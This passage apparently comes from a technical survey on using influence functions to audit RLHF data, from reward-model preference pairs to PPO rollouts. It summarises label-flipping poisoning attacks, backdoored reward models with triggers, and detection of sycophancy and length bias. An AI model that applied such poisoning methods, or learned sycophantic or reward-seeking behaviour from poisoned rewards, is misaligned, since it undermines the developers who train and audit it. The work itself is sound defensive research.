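The two factors in brackets are weights that shrink as a pair's margin grows. The rest of each term measures whether changing the reward model's parameters to raise the training pair's margin also raises the validation pair's margin, given how strongly the other data constrain those parameters. If it does, the term is negative, because the training pair lowers the validation loss. Training pairs with a positive total raise the validation loss, so they are the ones to inspect.

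*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) use the opposite sign. They describe removing an example, so they leave out the minus sign, and a positive score marks a helpful example. An auditor can tell which convention a program uses by scoring a validation pair against an exact copy of itself. The copy must be helpful, so its score has the sign the program gives to helpful examples.

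Flipping a label differs from removing the pair. A flip adds $m_i$ to the pair's loss, by the algebra of the previous section, so its estimated effect is

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\phi f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi m_i$$

The flip estimate is the earlier one-step estimate with $H^{-1}$ in place of the learning rate, and it doesn't contain the factor $1-\sigma(m_i)$. That matters when the reward model has already learned the poison. If the model ranks a poisoned pair in the order given by the false label, with a margin of 4, the factor is 0.02, which makes the removal score tiny. Flipping the label back could still change the model considerably, so the flip estimate may be better for ranking pairs.

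### Two pairs in a linear reward model

Suppose each response has two features, safety and conciseness, and its reward is their weighted sum, with weights (2, 0.2). A pair's margin is the weighted sum of its feature differences (chosen minus rejected), and the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights is the vector of those differences. Pair A has the difference (2, 0), so its margin is 4. Pair B has the difference (0, 1), so its margin is 0.2. The auditor wants to know which pairs led the model to prefer concise responses, so the auditor uses a target pair with the difference (0, 1). For now, let the Hessian be the identity matrix.

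| Flipped pair | Feature difference | Margin | Change in the target's margin | Change in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.2 | −1/N | +0.45/N |

Flipping A changes the weights by −(2, 0)/N, which doesn't affect the target's margin because its two responses are equally safe. Flipping B changes them by −(0, 1)/N, opposite to the target, which lowers its margin. To first order, A therefore has no influence on this behaviour, even though its margin is twenty times B's. With a target of (1, 0), the ranking reverses, because flipping A lowers the target's margin by 2/N and flipping B has no effect.

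The zero for pair A depends on the simple Hessian. Suppose that in the rest of the dataset the safer response is usually also the more concise one, so that the Hessian has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 off it. Its inverse has 1.33 on the diagonal and −0.67 off it. Flipping B now lowers the target's margin by 1.33/N, and flipping A raises it by the same amount. Flipping A reduces the weight on safety and increases the weight on conciseness, which still fits the pairs where the two go together. An auditor who treats the Hessian as the identity will miss such effects.

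### Making the inverse Hessian affordable

For the Bradley-Terry loss the Hessian is

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\sigma(m_i)\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\,\nabla_\phi m_i \nabla_\phi m_i^\top - \big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\,\nabla^2_\phi m_i\Big]$$

Many similar pairs make the first term large in the direction they share, so the inverse shrinks the effect of any one of them. This accounts for redundancy among pairs from the same ranking. The second term is zero for a linear reward model but not for a neural network, where it can have either sign. Researchers usually drop it, which leaves the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. Hong and colleagues point out that dropping it is harmless when the model predicts nearly every training example correctly and confidently. Reward models rarely do so because they learn from noisy comparisons, so the omission is riskier for them.

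The remaining matrix usually can't be inverted, because the model has far more weights than the dataset has pairs. The standard fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect, and that networks seldom reach the minimum that the derivation requires. A reward model trained for a single pass probably hasn't reached it. Influence scores are therefore more useful for ranking pairs than for predicting how much the model would change. Similarly, in earlier work that Hong and colleagues review, estimates of the effect of removing whole groups of examples ranked the groups well but could be far off in size.

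The Hessian's size is the other obstacle. Min and colleagues trained their reward models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Even so, their 8-billion-parameter model had 42 million trainable weights, and a full Hessian for those would take up about 7 petabytes.

They avoided it with a method that Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DataInf*. DataInf replaces the Hessian with the average outer product of the training gradients $g_i = \nabla_\phi\ell_i$, one layer at a time, and then swaps the order of averaging and inverting:

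$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{N\lambda}\sum_i \Big(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + g_i^\top g_i}\Big)$$

The right-hand side needs only dot products between gradients. On one dataset, DataInf took 13 seconds to score 4,500 examples, while the exact calculation took more than three hours.

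The swap isn't exact, and the resulting correction is small. In the formula, each example subtracts at most a $1/N$ share of one direction, so the subtractions within a layer add up to less than one full direction. DataInf therefore behaves much like a plain dot product of gradients, except along the few directions that many examples share. In tests on RoBERTa, a small language model, DataInf's scores correlated with the exact ones at 0.64 on one dataset, compared with 0.50 for the plain dot product. The correlation generally fell as the LoRA matrices grew from rank 1 to rank 4. Min and colleagues used rank 16 on a much larger model, where nobody can check the error directly.

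Storage was the remaining problem, since the gradients of 100,000 pairs would fill 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient with a random projection, shuffling its entries, multiplying each by +1 or −1 at random, and summing them in 65,536 bins. This approximately preserves dot products and cuts the total to 24.4 gigabytes. Compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and computing the scores took another 92 seconds, whereas DataInf alone took 28.8 hours. Compression barely changed detection. The stored gradients can also be reused, so an auditor who suspects several problems can try a new validation set with little extra computation.

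Conjugate gradient avoids DataInf's approximation. It solves $(H+\lambda I)\,x = \nabla_\phi f$ iteratively using Hessian-vector products, without storing the Hessian. Each training pair's score then comes from a dot product between its loss gradient and the same $x$.

### Detecting biased labels

To test whether influence scores can be used to find bad labels, Min and colleagues flipped some labels in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. They ran two experiments, each with 15,000 pairs. In the length experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In the sycophancy experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favour the response that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated as more sycophantic. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each set for four epochs, on a single workstation GPU. The validation sets contained examples without the bias: 2,629 pairs whose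 chosen response was shorter, and 171 whose chosen response was less sycophantic.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random flipped pair above a random unflipped one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
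| Entropy of its prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the validation set | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to the nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The confidence baseline ranks pairs by $\sigma(m)$, lowest first, which gives the same order as ranking them by reward margin. It therefore allows a direct comparison between influence and margin on the same reward model, and influence performs clearly better. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged which response in each pair was more helpful. At the same false positive rate, influence scores detected more flipped pairs than either model, though for length bias the lead over GPT-4o was only 5.3%.

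These scores can narrow an auditor's search, but the auditor must still read many unflipped pairs. At the threshold that catches 80% of the length-biased flips, the detector also flags 33.6% of the unflipped pairs. In a set of 15,000, the auditor would read about 5,500 pairs to find 787 flipped ones, or one in seven, compared with one in fifteen for a random sample. For sycophancy, the rate improves from about one in 24 to one in 16. The top-ranked pairs probably contain a higher share of flipped ones than these averages.

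Some of the false alarms may also be real errors by the original annotators. Min and colleagues scored the same data with its original labels, then had four people judge the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence on the concise validation set. The judges, who did not see the labels, disagreed with them in 47 cases, compared with 13 in a random sample. With the sycophancy validation set, they disagreed in 55 cases, compared with 33 in a random sample. Two of the four judges had co-written the paper.

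The evidence that correcting the labels helps is weaker. Min and colleagues flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained. Accuracy on the less sycophantic pairs rose from 55.6% to as much as 71.9%, above the 62.6% of a model trained on the original labels. But they had used the same 171 pairs to compute the scores, so the gain on fresh data could be smaller. In the length experiment, the model trained on the original labels ranked 58.5% of the concise validation pairs correctly and 41.8% of the verbose ones, which means it ranked the shorter response higher about 58% of the time, whichever response the annotators had chosen. Either the table contains an error or this model had learned almost nothing about helpfulness beyond length.

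The experiment also lacks a simpler baseline that sorts pairs by how much longer the chosen response is than the rejected one. This might have found many of the pairs flipped for length, since the chosen response is now longer in all of them. Influence functions are more valuable for properties such as sycophancy, where an auditor can collect examples but has no ready formula for measuring the property.

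Min and colleagues also simulated using influence scores to guide annotators. "Alice" is an expert who labels 432 pairs, and "Bob" is a non-expert who labels 8,218. Both use the same four ratings of each response (correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) but weight them differently. The researchers computed how much each of Bob's pairs influenced the loss on Alice's pairs, split his pairs at the median score, and fitted a classifier to separate the helpful half from the harmful half by their ratings. They then gave Bob the classifier's weights. His agreement with Alice, initially about 73%, improved by 15.8%, whereas splitting his pairs by either distance measure made it worse. The reward model's accuracy improved by only 2.2%. Real annotators would also disagree about the ratings themselves, which the simulation does not allow.

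### What the validation set decides

When Min and colleagues replaced the concise validation pairs with verbose ones, keeping the training data and reward model the same, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202. This is far below chance, so the ranking had nearly reversed and the flipped pairs now looked helpful. The longer response wins in the verbose validation pairs, so training labels that favour length lower the loss on them.

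An auditor therefore needs a fairly specific suspicion before computing any scores. With a validation set of ordinary pairs, the scores show which training pairs make the reward model worse overall, and a bias that many of the validation labels share will not show up as harmful. Using the full validation set of concise and verbose pairs still detected the length bias, but less well than using the concise pairs alone.

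The subject and style of the validation pairs also matter. When Min and colleagues used 145 concise pairs from HelpSteer2, a newer dataset with more varied prompts and responses from a different model, the AUC for length bias dropped to 0.620. The number of pairs matters less, since if they came from the same source as the training data, around 50 were enough for length bias and 100 for sycophancy, which is few enough to write or check by hand.

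It also helps if the two responses in a validation pair differ in the suspected property and little else. Sindlinger and colleagues use this idea to trace grammatical rules in pretraining data, subtracting an example's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a nearly identical correct one. For a preference pair, $\nabla_\phi m$ already includes this subtraction because it is the gradient of one score minus the gradient of the other, so whatever the two responses have in common largely cancels. If a model has stopped refusing certain requests, an auditor could pair a refusal with a compliant answer to the same request, of similar tone and length.

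The target function can also be the average margin over the validation pairs instead of the validation loss. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's data with randomly swapped labels and found that average margin and accuracy diverged as the share of swapped labels grew. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average margin of a reward model built on DeBERTa, and swapping 33% did the same for one built on Gemma-2-2B. An auditor who measures only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal.

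### Simpler gradient and distance scores

Without the inverse Hessian, the influence score reduces to gradient similarity, the dot product of the training pair's gradient with the validation gradient. This takes much less computation, but the evidence on how much accuracy it loses is mixed. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on ten types of maths problem, then used DataInf and gradient similarity to find training examples of the same type as a test problem. Nearly all of the 90 examples ranked most helpful by DataInf were of the right type, compared with only 26% for gradient similarity. Hong and colleagues also report that more accurate Hessians consistently give better scores, but their models were small classifiers of handwritten digits.

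The closest test on preference data is less clear. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) used TL;DR, a public set of human comparisons between summaries. To save compute, they kept only about 8,500 pairs with short summaries and discarded the texts being summarised. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA and used conjugate gradient to compute each pair's average influence on 100 validation pairs. They then removed the worst-scoring pairs and retrained from the original checkpoint.

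Removing the most harmful 10% of pairs raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on all pairs. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error is about three points either way, and the authors say the gain isn't statistically significant. Pruning by influence still beat the alternatives at 10%, while pruning by gradient similarity did about as well as removing pairs at random.

For helpful pairs the order reversed. Removing the 30% that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful brought the reward model down to chance, whereas removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that curvature matters mainly around harmful examples. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the two methods largely agreed on which pairs were worst and hardly at all on which were best. Noise may be part of the explanation. Their algorithm estimates the Hessian from a fresh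 batch of 20 pairs at every step, although conjugate gradient is designed for a fixed matrix. An auditor could reduce the noise without extra computation by averaging the validation gradients first and solving once with larger batches, since the average score needs only one solution.

Distance is an even simpler criterion, and it sometimes works better than gradients. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of choosing which labels to flip so that a reward model favours or disfavours a target. The gradient method estimates each label's effect on the target's reward through the inverse Hessian, much as an influence function does. The distance method picks the pairs containing the outcome most similar to the target. The gradient method generally did better on simulated robots. On Atari games the two were close when promoting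 a target, and distance tended to do better when demoting one. On product recommendations distance was clearly better for a neural network and slightly worse for a linear model. The gradient method was too computationally demanding to run on a language model.

This seems to conflict with Min and colleagues' results, where distance to the validation set was hardly better than guessing, but the two studies had different targets. Wu and colleagues targeted individual outcomes, which are often affected most by pairs containing something very similar. A bias towards length or flattery, by contrast, runs through pairs on every subject, so similarity in content is of little use for tracing it. An auditor who starts from one bad response should probably look at its nearest neighbours in the dataset before computing any gradients.

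### Influence on the reward model and on the policy

All these scores measure how a pair changes the way the reward model rates existing responses. The policy's responses during PPO may look less and less like the validation pairs as training goes on. The drop to 0.620 with HelpSteer2 shows how harmful such a mismatch can be, even before any policy is involved.

The validation loss also emphasizes the wrong cases for this purpose. It gives the most weight to pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, while PPO reinforces rollouts that score higher than the value model predicted. A preference pair could slightly improve the ranking of a thousand validation pairs and still raise the score of one unusual kind of response, which the policy then learns to produce. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that a more accurate reward model can yield a more harmful policy. An auditor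 has to look at the rollouts to see which scores changed the policy.

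## Scoring rollouts within one PPO round

The influence functions described so far rely on a fixed dataset, in which changing the weight of one preference pair leaves the others unchanged. But if a developer drops one rollout from the first round of PPO, the policy finishes that round with slightly different parameters. It then writes different responses in the second round, and those responses change the policy again.

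Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, explain why the usual attribution methods don't fit this setting. Even methods that account for the order of updates by following training step by step leave out how each update affects later data. This effect is hard to include because the policy samples its tokens at random, and gradients don't pass through a random draw. They warn that ignoring it could produce errors that grow exponentially over the rounds.

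Scoring rollouts one round at a time avoids the problem of training data that change with the policy. In each round, the policy generates a batch of responses, and the optimizer then takes several steps on that fixed batch. Each rollout can therefore be scored by how much it contributed to the change in weights over the round. These scores don't cover its influence on later rounds, which is left to other methods.

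### From a Taylor expansion to an influence score

Suppose the optimizer is at weights $\theta_j$ and takes a gradient step with learning rate $\eta_j$ on a minibatch $B_j$, where $\ell_i$ is the PPO loss of rollout $i$:

$$\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j - \eta_j \sum_{i\in B_j} \nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta_j)$$

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in a target function $f$:

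$$f(\theta_{j+1}) - f(\theta_j) \approx \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j)\cdot(\theta_{j+1}-\theta_j) = -\eta_j\sum_{i\in B_j}\nabla_\theta f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta_j)$$

The right-hand side is a sum with one term per rollout, so each rollout gets its own share of the change. Adding up a rollout's shares over all the steps that used it gives its influence score:

$$I_i = -\sum_{j:\,i\in B_j}\eta_j\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta_j)$$

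This method is TracIn, which *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced for supervised learning. With the sign used here, a positive score means the rollout raised $f$. The formula sums gradient similarity over training steps and doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, which suits PPO.

Calculating both gradients at every step takes a lot of compute, so Pruthi and colleagues use a few saved checkpoints instead. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the checkpoint version also gives two identical examples the same score, whereas the step-by-step version almost certainly gives them different scores because they are used at different points in training. The variant that needs the least compute uses only the last checkpoint. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language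 Models* (2024) calls this variant GradDot and notes that it is known to exaggerate the scores of outliers with very large gradients.

PPO has a built-in source of such outliers. At the start of a round the probability ratio is 1 for every rollout, so no clipping occurs. Ignoring the value and entropy terms, and treating a response as a single action with one advantage, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_i = -\hat A_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

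At this point, a rollout's score is proportional to $\hat A_i\,(\nabla_\theta f\cdot g_i)$. The first factor reflects how strongly PPO raises or lowers the response's probability, and the second reflects how much raising that probability would increase $f$. A rollout whose reward is far from the value model's prediction has a large positive or negative advantage, which increases the magnitude of its score.

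### Action and return as targets

Hu and colleagues mostly worked with simulated control tasks, where the unit of training is a single record containing a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward, the value estimate and the advantage. They defined two target functions:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s), \qquad f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{start}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)\big]$$

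The action target measures how likely the policy is to take a particular action in a particular state. The return target is a proxy for the policy's expected total reward, which is too noisy to use directly. This target rises when better-than-expected actions become more likely and worse-than-expected ones less likely. It is an expectation over the actions of $\pi_{\text{start}}$, the policy at the start of the round. Since that policy generated the training records, they can also serve as the validation set, so the method needs no extra sampling.

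Substituting the return target into the score at the start of the round shows what this reuse involves. With $n$ records,

$$I_i \propto \frac{\hat A_i}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat A_j\; g_i\cdot g_j$$

A record scores well if its advantage-weighted gradient aligns with those of the other records. The score also includes the dot product of the record's weighted gradient with itself, divided by $n$. This term, $\hat A_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2/n$, is never negative, so it gives each record a small bonus, which is larger for records with extreme advantages. Scoring against a separate validation set would remove the bonus.

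The most harmful records in the control tasks had wrong advantages. In FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, they included poor moves with positive advantages and good moves with negative ones. In MiniGrid, another navigation task, the agent got a positive advantage even when it wandered away from the goal. Hu and colleagues checked this pattern in FrozenLake by estimating the true advantages from repeated simulations, and found that many of the harmful records had advantages with the wrong sign as well as a large error.

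For the action target, the researchers traced how a policy in a driving simulation learned to slow down behind another car. In the first rounds, the most influential records paired slowing down with a positive advantage, or another action with a negative one, whatever the traffic situation. Later, the top records came from situations like the target, with a car close ahead. Once learning had nearly converged, most scores were close to zero and dominated by noise. An auditor who saves only the final round may therefore find nothing, even if the method works. The useful rounds are those in which the behaviour was becoming more common, so a developer who wants to allow such audits has to store checkpoints and rollouts throughout training.

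### Filtering rollouts during training

If the scores identify harmful records, removing those records should improve the policy. Hu and colleagues first tested this on single rounds by deleting all records with negative scores and repeating the round from the same starting weights. This mostly improved the policy, whereas deleting a similar number of records at random mostly made it worse. Round 9 of the driving task was an exception, and in that round ordinary PPO was itself making the policy worse. The return target uses the same advantages as PPO, so the researchers expect it to be reliable only while PPO is making progress.

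They then built the filter into training as iterative influence-based filtering (IIF). Each round has four steps:

1. The policy generates a batch of records.
2. The program scores every record against the return target, using only the weights at the start of the round.
3. It discards a set share of the records with negative scores, starting with the lowest.
4. PPO trains on the rest, and the updated policy generates the next batch.

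Across six control tasks, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same performance. The researchers chose the best share of negative records to discard for each task, from 6.25% to 50%, so these gains are probably somewhat optimistic. Discarding all the negative records usually worked less well. The effect of removing many records together is not the sum of their individual scores, so deleting every record that scores below zero may also be a mistake in an audit.

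Simpler filters did well only in the easiest task, FrozenLake, where discarding records whose advantage had the wrong sign worked about as well as IIF. In MiniGrid, the same filter did worse than standard PPO, probably because the agent seldom visited the same state twice and the estimates of the true advantages were too noisy. The problem would be far worse for a language model, since almost every partial response is new.

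The language model experiment used GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. It continued prompts from a public collection designed to provoke toxic text, and an existing toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Hu and colleagues scored whole responses in this experiment, using the advantage at the last token, where the classifier's verdict arrives:

$$f^{\text{seq}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi_{\text{start}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\hat A_{\text{last}}(x,y)\big]$$

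With the original return target, IIF improved faster than standard PPO at first but soon levelled off at about the same result. With the sequence target, it converged to a higher reward than standard PPO in about half as many rounds. Discarding around half of the rollouts also halved the time per round, so the whole run was about four times as fast. Scoring the 256 rollouts in a round took about 2 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for an ordinary optimization phase.

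Toxicity also fell on a separate set of prompts according to a second classifier, but that classifier's name, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, suggests it was built for Danish, which would make the result weak evidence for English text. The reward came from a ready-made classifier, so the experiment included no preference pairs or reward model trained on them.

Faster training shows that the filter helps on average, but not that the scores predict the effect of removing particular records. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing subsets of the data in two consecutive rounds of PPO, retraining, and comparing the measured effects with the TracIn scores. The rank correlation was 0.06 for one simulated robot and 0.14 for another, where 1 would be perfect. Part of the shortfall may come from effects that carry over into the second round, which a one-round score doesn't measure. In language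 model training, the optimizer is another likely source of error. The Taylor expansion above assumes plain gradient descent, but Hu and colleagues trained GPT-Neo with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step.

### Two other validation sets

Later methods keep the dot product but replace the validation set. *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InfOES, which uses eight validation prompts that represent the goal of training. At the start of each round, the policy answers these prompts, taking the most likely token at each position to reduce randomness. The reward model scores the answers, and InfOES computes the average gradient of their log probabilities, weighted by their advantages. It then takes the dot product of this gradient with each training rollout's gradient, drops the 15% of rollouts with the lowest dot products,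 and runs the usual PPO update on the rest.

I-PPO, the method of Shu and colleagues, doesn't have the policy answer the validation prompts at all. It uses existing answers that people prefer, such as worked solutions to maths problems, and computes the gradient of the ordinary supervised loss on them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D_{\text{val}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{val}}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

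A rollout's score is the dot product of this gradient with the gradient of its PPO loss. Both are gradients of losses, so a positive score means that training on the rollout makes the preferred answers more likely. I-PPO discards every rollout with a negative score and weights the others in proportion to their scores, with the weights scaled to average 1.

| | IIF | InfOES | I-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
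| Validation prompts | The round's own prompts | Eight chosen prompts | A validation split, or 10% of the training data |
| Validation answers | The round's own rollouts | New answers from the policy | Existing answers that people prefer |
| What makes an answer good | Its advantage | Its advantage | Its place in the validation set |
| Rollouts removed | Some or all with negative scores | The lowest 15% | All with negative scores |
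| Weight of the rest | Equal | Equal | Proportional to the score |

Gong and colleagues tested InfOES on harmlessness and helpfulness, using a reward model trained on seven public preference datasets. It raised the average reward after PPO, across three sets of prompts and both goals, from 3.04 to 3.21 for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and from 3.65 to 3.83 for Alpaca-7B. The gains were largest when the training prompts mixed safety questions with maths, programming and casual chat. On that mixture, TinyLlama's harmlessness reward rose from 2.41 to 2.92, and the whole run took 11% less time.

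These figures are scores from a reward model, so they mainly show that the policy became better at earning reward. The reward model used for training was not very accurate. On a standard benchmark, it ranked 72% of safety comparisons correctly but only 46% of difficult chat comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 preferred the InfOES responses to those from other rollout-selection methods, but Gong and colleagues report no GPT-4 comparison with PPO on all the rollouts.

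Another experiment by Gong and colleagues gives better evidence that the scores carry information. They trained TinyLlama on a quarter of each round's rollouts. The test reward was −1.76 with the highest-scoring quarter, −2.04 with a random quarter, and −4.49 with the lowest-scoring quarter, which is worse than the untrained model's −3.08.

The choice of the eight prompts mattered little as long as they concerned the right subject. Two random draws from the harmlessness data worked almost as well as the chosen set. Replacing two of the eight prompts with unrelated ones removed more than half of the gain, and replacing four removed all of it.

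Shu and colleagues tested I-PPO on reasoning instead of safety, using five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and five sets of problems. In all 25 combinations, the share of sampled answers that were correct was 3 to 13 percentage points higher than with standard PPO. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 55.7% to 68.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 38.7% to 43.4% on the harder MATH set. Gains were smaller, from about zero to 7 points, when taking the most common of eight answers to each question. I-PPO uses worked solutions in its updates and standard PPO doesn't, so some of the improvement may come from this extra supervision rather than from removing bad rollouts.

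I-PPO's reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so one of its side results is relevant to auditing because it shows what a trusted target can add to a reward. Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for flawed reasoning in rollouts that reached the correct answer. In Llama 3's maths rollouts, 27% of those with negative scores skipped essential steps, compared with 11% of those with positive scores. Wrong logic that happened to give the correct answer was rarer, at 2.1% and 0.8%. All these rollouts counted as successes under the reward, but comparing them with human-preferred solutions still separated flawed from sound reasoning to some extent. That separation may partly reflect style, since the worked solutions usually include each step.

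GRPO complicates this kind of scoring because removing one response changes the group's average reward, and therefore the advantages of the other responses. Shu and colleagues built their method on PPO for this reason. Gong and colleagues also applied theirs to GRPO and still found higher average rewards, though the gains on Alpaca-7B were smaller than with PPO.

### When the reward is poisoned

None of these studies tested poisoned preference data, so we have to use the formulas to infer the consequences for an auditor. Those consequences differ sharply between the targets.

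In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, an advantage-based target helped identify a mistake by the reward model. A prompt asked how to humiliate someone with a joke, and the policy responded with advice about kindness and respect. The reward model gave the response a poor reward of −1.02. InfOES gave the rollout an influence score of −0.53, low enough to mark it as harmful to training. Another response, which suggested car parts to steal, received a reward of −4.375 but an influence score of +0.50, because training on it would make such responses less likely. Both influence scores make sense if the reward model scored most of the validation answers correctly, so that an isolated error stood out.

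Poisoning produces errors that push the policy in the same direction. Suppose a policy answers a triggered prompt harmfully 20% of the time and refuses otherwise, and a single parameter controls the log odds of the harmful answer. The gradient of the log probability is then 0.8 for the harmful answer and −0.2 for the refusal. A poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer +1 and the refusal −1. If the value model predicts the average reward of −0.6, the advantages are 1.6 and −0.4.

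| Rollout | Advantage | Score with the poisoned advantages as target | Score with a trusted refusal as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 1.6 | +0.41 | −0.26 |
| Refusal | −0.4 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

With an advantage-based target, the harmful rollout looks like the most helpful one in the batch. The reward model's error appears in both the training gradient and the target gradient, so the two align. IIF would keep the rollout, and an auditor searching for negative scores would miss it. If the target is instead the log probability of a trusted refusal, the harmful rollout's score becomes negative. The refusal rollout's score is also slightly negative, because its low reward trains the policy to refuse less often. An auditor looking only for harmful text would miss that contribution.

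The outcome is less certain in real batches, which contain both triggered and ordinary prompts. A backdoored reward model still scores answers to ordinary prompts more or less correctly. Early in PPO, the policy has hardly learned to distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones, so a rollout that makes harmful answers more likely after the trigger probably makes them more likely elsewhere too. Its score against eight ordinary safety prompts, as in InfOES, could then be negative even though the advantages come from the poisoned reward model. As the policy learns to respond to the trigger, the two kinds of prompt should affect each other less, and the score should move towards zero. If this reasoning is right, early rounds offer the best chance of catching a backdoor. They offer no such chance when the poison has no trigger. If the flipped labels favour long answers everywhere, as in Wang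 and colleagues' attack, the reward model will also favour long answers to the validation prompts.

Trusted answers avoid the inherited error, but they have to cover the behaviour in question. In the example above, the gradient of a refusal's log probability is minus the probability of the harmful answer. On an ordinary prompt that the policy refuses 99.9% of the time, that gradient is only −0.001, so a validation set of ordinary refusals would provide almost no information about the backdoor. The auditor needs prompts on which the policy misbehaves, which for a backdoor usually means prompts containing the trigger. Shu and colleagues also warn that errors in the validation answers make the scores less accurate.

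An auditor who already has one bad response can use it directly. Hu and colleagues' action target carries over to language models as $\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{bad}}\mid x)$, and it contains no rewards at all. Subtracting this from the log probability of an acceptable response to the same prompt gives a target that measures the preference between the two:

$$f(\theta) = \log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{good}}\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{bad}}\mid x)$$

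Rollouts with strongly negative scores are then the ones that moved the policy towards the bad response in that round. Hu and colleagues tested the action target only in simulated control tasks, so its accuracy for language models is unknown. Even a perfectly accurate score would identify only a response that the policy wrote and the reward model rewarded. The auditor would still have to find the preference pairs behind that reward.

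## Following a rollout's influence across training rounds

A one-round score measures a rollout's effect on the policy at the end of that round. PPO then continues, often for hundreds of rounds, which can strengthen, erase or reverse that effect. In LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found that some records of the agent steadying the craft looked harmful right after the round that used them but improved the policy several rounds later. One-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode. Liu and colleagues' method, RL-IF, estimates a rollout's effect on the policy after several rounds.

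### Removing one rollout from one update

RL-IF approximates a quantity that Liu and colleagues call RL-LOO. PPO usually passes over each batch several times, so the same rollout occurs in several minibatches, and RL-LOO concerns just one of these occurrences. Let $z$ be a rollout in minibatch $l$ of round $k$, and let $\theta_T$ be the policy's weights after the last round. Let $\tilde\theta_T^{-z}$ be the weights that would have resulted if the developer had left $z$ out of that one minibatch and carried on training. Then

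$$\text{RL-LOO}(z;f) = f\big(\tilde\theta_T^{-z}\big) - f(\theta_T)$$

The idea comes from supervised learning. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) defines a similar quantity and points out that the same example can have different effects early and late in training. In supervised learning, removing an example doesn't change the later minibatches, but in RL-LOO the altered policy generates new responses and training continues on those.

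In their experiments, Liu and colleagues reverse the sign of Hu and colleagues' return target and take the rollouts and advantages from the final policy. A negative RL-LOO then means that removing the rollout would have raised the return, so negative scores again mark harmful rollouts. If an auditor's target is instead the log probability of a good response minus that of a bad one, removing a harmful rollout raises the target, so harmful rollouts have positive scores.

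### Carrying a small change forward

Nobody can afford to retrain for every occurrence, so RL-IF follows a very small change instead. Suppose the developer reduces the weight of $z$ in its minibatch from 1 to $1-\varepsilon$. Let $\Delta_t^{(j)}$ be the rate at which the policy's weights after step $j$ of round $t$ change as $\varepsilon$ rises from zero. With learning rate $\eta_k$ and minibatch size $b$, the change starts as

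$$\Delta_k^{(l)} = \frac{\eta_k}{b}\,\nabla_\theta \ell\big(\theta_k^{(l-1)}, z\big)$$

which simply undoes the push that $z$ gave to the weights. From there it spreads in two ways.

The optimization effect arises because the next step starts from different weights and therefore computes a different gradient, even on the same rollouts. Differentiating an ordinary gradient step shows that each step multiplies the change by a matrix containing the second derivatives of the loss:

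$$A_t^{(j)} = I - \frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla^2_\theta \ell\big(\theta_t^{(j-1)},x\big)$$

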